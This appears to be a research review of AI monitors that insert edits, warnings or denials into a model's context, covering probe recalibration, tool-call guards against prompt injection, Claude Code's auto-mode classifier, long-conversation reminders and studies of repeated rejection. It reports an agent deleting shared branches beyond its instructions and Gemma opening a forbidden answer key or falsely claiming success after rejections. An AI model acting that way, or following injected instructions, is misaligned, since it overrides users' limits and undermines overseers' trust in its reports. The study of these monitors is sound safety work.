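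Perdomo and colleagues make a similar distinction between a stable model, which stays the same when refitted on the data its use produces, and an optimal one, which gives the best results once its effects on that data are counted. A threshold can be stable without being optimal because recalibration takes the current error rate as given and does not account for the further errors that a lower threshold might have prevented by causing more edits.

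Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend a holdout set, a random group of patients for whom doctors receive no score. This group shows what happens without the model's influence. They argue that patients who received a score but no treatment are no substitute. Unflagged claims in an inline run are no substitute either, since the policy may have written them after reading several edits.

Patients who are held back lose the benefit of the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total loss can grow as slowly as $N^{2/3}$ for a population of size $N$, so a population eight times as large has only four times the loss. The problem is smaller still for a language model. A hospital cannot both treat and not treat the same patient, but a builder can run the same prompt twice, once with the monitor silent and once with it inline, and show the user only the inline answer.

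### A procedure for recalibration

A builder needs runs with the monitor's edits turned off to measure what the monitor achieves, and runs with the edits turned on to set its threshold, because in use the monitor evaluates text that its earlier edits have affected.

1. **Keep a random share of runs silent.** Choose them before generation starts, perhaps one in twenty, or rerun a random sample of recent prompts silently.
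2. **Grade a random sample of answers of both kinds.** The grader should check every claim, including those the monitor did not flag. Flagged claims alone give the precision but not the recall or the base rate. Leave out claims inside edits, and judge each of the others as it stood before any edit.
3. **Compare the base rates.** If the silent rate is steady and the inline rate has fallen, the edits are probably still working. If both have fallen, something else has changed, such as the policy or the questions that users ask.
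4. **Check the scores on edited text.** About 70% of the claims that score near 0.7 should be false. Check this separately for claims with no earlier edits, a few and many, because a probe could be accurate at the start of an answer and wrong by the end.
5. **Correct the scores.** If they still rank claims well but give the wrong probabilities, fit a simple curve that converts each score into the observed share of false claims. If the ranking itself has become worse, retrain the probe with edited answers in its training data.
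6. **Reset the threshold** to the point where the corrected probability equals the break-even precision.
7. **Repeat the measurements**, since the new threshold will change the text again.

Step 6 depends on the probability for a claim right at the threshold. The monitor's overall precision also averages in claims with much higher scores, so it can be high even when the flags just above the threshold do more harm than good.

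RLFR's figures show how this could happen. Suppose its scores were accurate in the trained policy's silent runs and that only the base rate then changed, from $b_0$ to $b_1$. The odds that a claim is false change by the factor

$$\frac{b_1/(1-b_1)}{b_0/(1-b_0)} = \frac{0.163/0.837}{0.249/0.751} \approx 0.59$$

A claim that scores 0.7 would now have only a 58% chance of being false, below the 64% needed for the direct effect, even though the overall precision is 85%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would bring the chance for a claim at the threshold up to 64%, and raising it to 0.80 would bring it back to 70%.

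This correction could raise the threshold too far. The trained policy's inline precision was higher than the base rate alone predicts, so the scores may already have fallen on edited text, which has the same effect as a higher threshold. The procedure therefore measures the scores on edited text before moving the threshold. The calculation also leaves out the effect of each edit on later claims. A builder can account for this by randomly assigning answers to the new threshold or one or two nearby values, then comparing the number of true and false claims in the whole text.

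The sample does not need to be very large. With two hundred inline answers and about six flags in each, a precision near 0.85 has a standard error of about one percentage point. The true standard error is somewhat larger because flags in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. Estimates for claims with many earlier edits will be less certain because there are fewer such claims.

Sometimes no threshold is good enough. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) compares ways to set a threshold for probes that predict when a robot will fail. One method always produced a threshold, but it kept false alarms below the target in only 57 to 71% of runs on familiar tasks and in at most 21% on new ones. Another gave no threshold when the data could not support the target, and met its targets far more often on new tasks.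 Neither method can guarantee its results when the new data differ from the calibration data, so even a cautious threshold set on runs without edits may fail on edited text.

If the monitor cannot be made precise enough, a second check may help more than a higher threshold. Prasad and colleagues suggest passing uncertain cases to a more expensive verifier. Suppose a web search confirmed 90% of the correct flags and 20% of the false alarms. At a base rate of 5%, precision would rise from 55% to about 84%, while recall would fall from 61% to 55%. The cost of this check falls as the policy improves, because the monitor sends it fewer claims.

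## Warnings inserted into agent tasks and long conversations

Some monitors flag harmful conduct rather than factual errors. For example, an agent (a language model that can run commands, edit files or send messages) may be about to delete something its user wants to keep, or a chatbot may be encouraging a user's delusion. The monitor can then insert a warning for the model to read before it continues.

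A factual correction concerns one claim, but a warning is closer to an instruction and can affect everything the model does afterwards. It may change the model's tone or willingness to help as well as its accuracy, and counting false claims would miss most of these changes. The warning may also stay in the context for hundreds of steps, and some systems repeat it.

Warnings usually appear outside the model's answer, either at the end of the user's message or in place of a command's result. Developers can therefore use them with models that don't accept a partly written answer, including the largest commercial models.

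### Returning the guard's reasons to the agent

A guard is a monitor that checks each tool call (a command to outside software) before it runs. If the guard flags a call, the simplest response is to end the task. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared this with telling the agent what was wrong and letting it choose another step.

Mou and colleagues' guard reads the user's request, the history and the agent's proposed tool call, and writes a short analysis. It then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is connected to a prompt injection (an attacker's instruction planted in text the agent reads), and whether the call is safe. In the feedback system, the agent receives the analysis and all three judgments. For comparison, Mou and colleagues also put the guard into LlamaFirewall, which ends the task after the guard raises a flag.

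They tested both systems on AgentDojo and ASB, two sets of tasks that contain prompt injections. ASB places the injection directly in the prompt or indirectly in a tool's results. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the injected task.

| Agent | Test | Attack succeeds: no guard | Guard ends task | Guard gives reasons | User's task completed: no guard | Guard ends task | Guard gives reasons |
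|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 56.2% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 26.9% | 20.8% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o | ASB, direct | 82.3% | 5.5% | 6.8% | 12.5% | 2.8% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4o | ASB, indirect | 80.0% | 5.5% | 6.2% | 48.0% | 46.6% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AgentDojo | 17.6% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 42.6% | 36.5% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ASB, direct | 95.3% | 5.8% | 7.3% | 18.8% | 4.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ASB, indirect | 86.5% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 58.1% |

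Feedback was almost as safe as ending the task, and agents given feedback completed 2 to 26 percentage points more of their users' tasks. They completed at least as many as with no guard, probably because the injections had been diverting unguarded agents from their work. The comparison is imperfect because LlamaFirewall also filters the agent's input with a second detector, which may have reduced the number of tasks completed.

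An agent can't finish a task that the system has ended, so part of the gain comes from letting it continue. Mou and colleagues ran another test that helps separate this from the effect of the reasons, giving the agent only the guard's safety rating. With Qwen2.5-14B and the indirect ASB attacks, the agent completed 50.0% of users' tasks when the guard ended the task, 52.5% when the agent received only the rating, and 58.1% when it received the full reasons. In this test, the reasons increased completion more than permission to continue did.

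The guard's reasons had an even larger effect on safety. Attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time when the agent saw only the rating and 7.0% when it saw the reasons. The guard was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the agent responded to the text. The published results cover whole tasks, so they don't show whether the agent only replaced the flagged call or also behaved more safely for the rest of the task.

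Mou and colleagues found that without a guard, the agent's next-token probabilities became more concentrated as a task went on, and that the guard's feedback spread them out again at risky steps. They interpret this as the agent exploring safer options. But Asvin G. and Lindsey found that chat models are less certain after text they did not write, so inserting unrelated text from another model might have a similar effect.

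**False-alarm rates.** *ToolSafe* reports each guard's accuracy and recall, from which we can calculate the false-alarm rate. The guard wrongly flagged about 4% of safe calls in ASB and 7% in AgentDojo. In AgentHarm, a benchmark built around harmful requests, it wrongly flagged 46%, though only 206 calls were safe. These rates come from recorded tasks and may differ in tasks that the guard's feedback has changed.

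Feedback from a guard with more false alarms can make an agent complete fewer tasks than it would with no guard. ShieldAgent-THU, another guard in the comparison, wrongly flagged about 54% of safe calls in AgentDojo. With its feedback, Qwen2.5-14B completed 26.4% of users' tasks, down from 42.6% with no guard. The two guards also write different feedback, so false alarms may not explain the whole loss.

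*StepGuard* (2026) describes a smaller guard, with 4 billion parameters, that also explains why a call is unsafe. Its training gives extra weight to either safe or unsafe calls, whichever the guard currently judges less accurately, to keep misses and false alarms in balance.

### Rewriting a thought before the action

Many agents write a short thought, or plan, before each tool call. A monitor can rewrite an unsafe thought and let the agent choose its action based on the new version. The agent then sees no warning and no sign that the thought was changed.

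*MirrorGuard* (2026) applies this to agents that operate a computer. It prompts the rewriting model to copy a safe thought word for word, turn an unsafe one into a safe thought that still serves the user's goal, and refuse if the user's instruction is itself unsafe. The copying rule resembles RLFR's option to maintain a claim. If the rewriter follows this rule, it adds nothing to the context when a thought is safe.

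*AgentBoundary* (2026) tested a trained rewriter in ten combinations of model and agent software. In all ten, agents completed more legitimate tasks with the rewriter, including more from a set of difficult harmless tasks. In eight, the rewriter maintained or improved safety on tasks with hidden malicious aims. GuardAgent, which writes code to decide whether to allow each tool call, also improved safety on the hidden malicious tasks. But with all four models in that comparison, agents completed fewer of the difficult harmless tasks with GuardAgent than with either the rewriter or an untrained version of the rewriter's setup.

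Rewriting a thought does not block anything, so any change in the next action must come from the agent reading different text. The method therefore isolates the in-context effect better than a guard that also stops a call. But a score for the whole task combines the action right after the rewrite with all the later ones. Logging the original thought, the rewritten thought and every subsequent action would let a builder separate them.

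### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve most commands, and they accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides for them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces this as the default for everyone on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans who has not chosen another setting.

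The classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. This makes its decision harder to influence through a persuasive argument from the agent or an instruction planted in a web page. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" of a code project, and the agent tried to delete the copies on a shared server. Auto mode would block that call because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

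The agent receives a denial instead of the result of the call. The denial includes the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in total, the system stops the agent and prompts the user to decide what to do.

Auto mode also has a separate probe that scans files, web pages and other results before the agent reads them. If a result appears to contain a prompt injection, the system leaves the text in place and adds a warning to distrust it and return to the user's request.

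Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. A quick, deliberately strict check flagged calls, and a slower check then rechecked those calls.

| | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of overstepping missed | 6.6% | 17% |
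| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% figure comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The false-alarm rate is much more certain, and it explains why the agent continues after a denial. If false alarms were independent, about one in three sessions with 100 checked calls would have at least one, and a system that stopped at every flag would end all of those sessions.

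Anthropic says a false alarm usually leads to only one retry, but gives no figures. It also does not report how often users' tasks succeed or what the agent does after a denial, so the published rates cover only the blocked step. After a denial, the agent might become more careful, try the same thing by another route or give up on a legitimate task.

Branching from a saved point is harder with an agent than with a written answer, because the experimenter also has to restore the files, accounts and databases that the agent has changed. The experimenter can avoid this by having the system block every flagged call as usual, but randomly choose whether to give the agent a full reason or only a notice of denial. Comparing the ten calls that follow each denial across the two groups would show how the reason affects what the agent does next.

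### Automated reminders in conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *System Prompts* collects the instructions Claude receives at the start of conversations in Anthropic's apps. In the version for Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to expect six kinds of automated message, including "cyber warning", "ethics reminder" and "long conversation reminder". A classifier or other conditions can trigger them.

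The long-conversation reminder goes at the end of the user's message. Its stated purpose is to help Claude remember its instructions. Claude should follow it where it is relevant and otherwise carry on as normal. Users can also write there, so they could imitate a message from Anthropic. The prompt therefore advises caution about any such text that encourages Claude to act against its values, and states that Anthropic never sends reminders that loosen Claude's restrictions. Builders who put a monitor's warnings in the user's turn need a similar rule.

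In 2025, some users could read the reminder in the reasoning that Claude displays. Fitzgerald quotes several passages from it in *The Long Conversation Problem*. Claude was supposed to avoid opening replies with praise for the user's question or idea, assess theories critically, give honest feedback even when the user might not welcome it, and avoid reinforcing beliefs that seemed to come from mania or psychosis.

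Most of these passages also appear in the system prompt that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. For that model, the reminder mostly repeated instructions it already had, but placed them much closer to the point where Claude begins its reply. If the reminder changed the model's behavior, this was probably due more to its position and repetition than to its content.

Fitzgerald describes Claude turning from a collaborator into a cold critic, and quotes a user whose long conversations all ended up being about the reminders. Codependent AI's *The Truth About Long Conversation Reminders*, written partly in the voice of an AI persona, recounts a night in September 2025 when Claude dropped a role it had been playing, treated the user's attachment to that role as a possible delusion, and suggested professional help. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* argues that inserted reminders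 damage trust and that Anthropic should instead end conversations it seriously suspects or use a separate classifier.

None of these complaints and arguments compares similar conversations with and without the reminder, so they don't measure its effect. People who disliked the reminder had more reason to write about it, and Claude's tone might have changed in a long conversation even without it. Some of the distress came from reading the reminder itself, which made users feel accused of being unstable. That harm could occur even if Claude's replies stayed the same.

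By April 2026, Anthropic had added a statement to the system prompt that reasonable disagreement with Claude does not count as detachment from reality. This answers part of the criticism. Codependent AI also repeats a second-hand claim that Anthropic softened the reminder after a petition in late 2025, but the April prompt describes the reminder without giving its wording. According to *System prompts*, a more recent version of the page, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt for current models, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. The instructions in a user's chat may therefore differ from the published ones.

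Anthropic gives no figures there for the reminder's effect. To measure it, a researcher could branch long conversations just before the reminder, adding the reminder to one copy and unrelated instructions of the same length to the other. Graders would need to score warmth and willingness to help separately from accuracy, because a reply that points out a real flaw in a user's theory may be both colder and more accurate. The change in tone alone should not count as a failure.

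### Telling a model repeatedly that it is wrong

A reminder repeated every turn, or a guard that repeatedly denies calls, gives the model a long series of objections. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) studied such a series by rejecting models' answers up to seven times. Some tasks were unsolvable number puzzles. Others were ordinary requests or factual questions, such as the capital of France, where the model's first answer could well be right.

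Claude Sonnet 4 scored the emotional language in each reply from 0 to 10. A score of 5 or more indicated strong negative emotion, such as "Why is my brain struggling?", and the top scores went to incoherent breakdowns. When GPT-5-mini rescored a sample of 260 replies, 78% of its scores were within one point of the originals.

With Gemma-3-27B, the average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and more than 70% of the eight-turn conversations reached 5 or higher. Gemini models also produced distressed language, though without the breakdowns. Less than 1% of conversations with the other models, from the Claude, GPT, Grok, Qwen and OLMo families, reached 5 or higher. The reaction therefore depends strongly on the model, and size alone does not explain it.

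Soligo and colleagues trace the difference to the later stages of training. They gave six models the same partly written replies to continue. Before their final training, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo produced similar amounts of negative language. That training increased the amount in Gemma and reduced it in the other two.

Distressed text already in the context also affected what the model wrote next. A short round of training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies cut the share of Gemma's replies with high scores from 35% to 0.3%. But when the researchers had the retrained model continue a reply that was already extremely distressed, 38% of its continuations scored 5 or more. The training prevented most spirals but did not teach the model to recover from one, and no model they tested recovered consistently.

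In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's distressed language is accompanied by misbehavior. They rejected Gemma-3-27B's answers up to seven times, then gave it a chance to misbehave, for example by opening a forbidden answer key, claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle or agreeing with a false statement. In matching conversations, the model received the same number of neutral replies instead of rejections.

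The model misbehaved 49% of the time after seven neutral replies and 65% of the time after seven rejections. Nearly all the increase came from opening the answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common. In one reply, the model wrote that it had exhausted all logical approaches and would now read the key.

This design separates the later behaviour from the earlier steps better than any of the agent studies do. The researchers measured misbehaviour at a new opportunity after the rejections, and the neutral conversations controlled for length. The rejections did not fix or block anything, so the 16-point rise is entirely a change in what the model did next. However, the result comes from one model, and the effect did not extend to an unrelated arithmetic task, where Gemma was no worse at correcting errors after rejections.

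It is less clear why the model misbehaved. Probes for frustration and desperation, trained on other text, helped predict which conversations would end in misbehaviour. But when Jhaveri and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards desperation, misbehaviour fell slightly, about as much as when they pushed equally hard in a random direction. The pushes were small, so this is only weak evidence against desperation as a cause. A simpler possibility is that after seven failures, reading the key looked like the only way left to satisfy the user.

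These results seem to conflict with *ToolSafe*, where feedback made agents safer, but the feedback differed. A guard in *ToolSafe* explained what was wrong with a particular call, and there was usually a safe way to continue. In the puzzle conversations, Gemma was told only "Still wrong. Think harder," and no correct answer existed. An experiment could show which difference matters by varying the explanation and the availability of a safe alternative separately.

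Training can make a model less sensitive to rejection, but it may also make the model worse at noticing real mistakes. Jhaveri and colleagues trained one version of Gemma towards a joyful persona. Its frustration scores under rejection fell by 2.1 points, but it caught only 25% of planted errors, compared with 41% for the original model. They trained another version on its own correct solutions, in a calm tone, and on examples of finding and fixing an error. Its scores fell by 1.8 points, and it repaired faulty steps slightly more often than the original. The examples of fixing errors seem to explain the improvement, because training on the calm solutions without them made the model slightly worse at repairs.

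The researchers gave the original and retrained models identical histories of seven rejections to check that the training had changed more than the tone of their writing. All the retrained models misbehaved less, by 12 to 39 points. Most also improved by about as much after neutral histories, so the training had improved their behavior in general rather than specifically making them more resistant to rejection. The exceptions were the joyful persona and a version trained on documents that present failure in a better light, and both had become worse at correcting errors.

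RLFR's policy is also a Gemma model, though a smaller one. RLFR's edits are in the policy's own voice and concern different claims, so they may not have the same effect as a user repeatedly rejecting the same answer. Apologies and self-criticism would still be worth counting in answers with many edits, especially those where the policy begins to disown its subject.

Auto mode gives some protection against a long series of denials because it stops the agent after three in a row, well short of the seven rejections in the Gemma experiment. But a session could still include nineteen denials if allowed calls came between them. Gemma's frustrated language nearly disappeared after one neutral turn, but its answers to a questionnaire about negative feelings stayed worse than before. An allowed call might therefore make an agent sound calm again without fully undoing the effect of the earlier denials.
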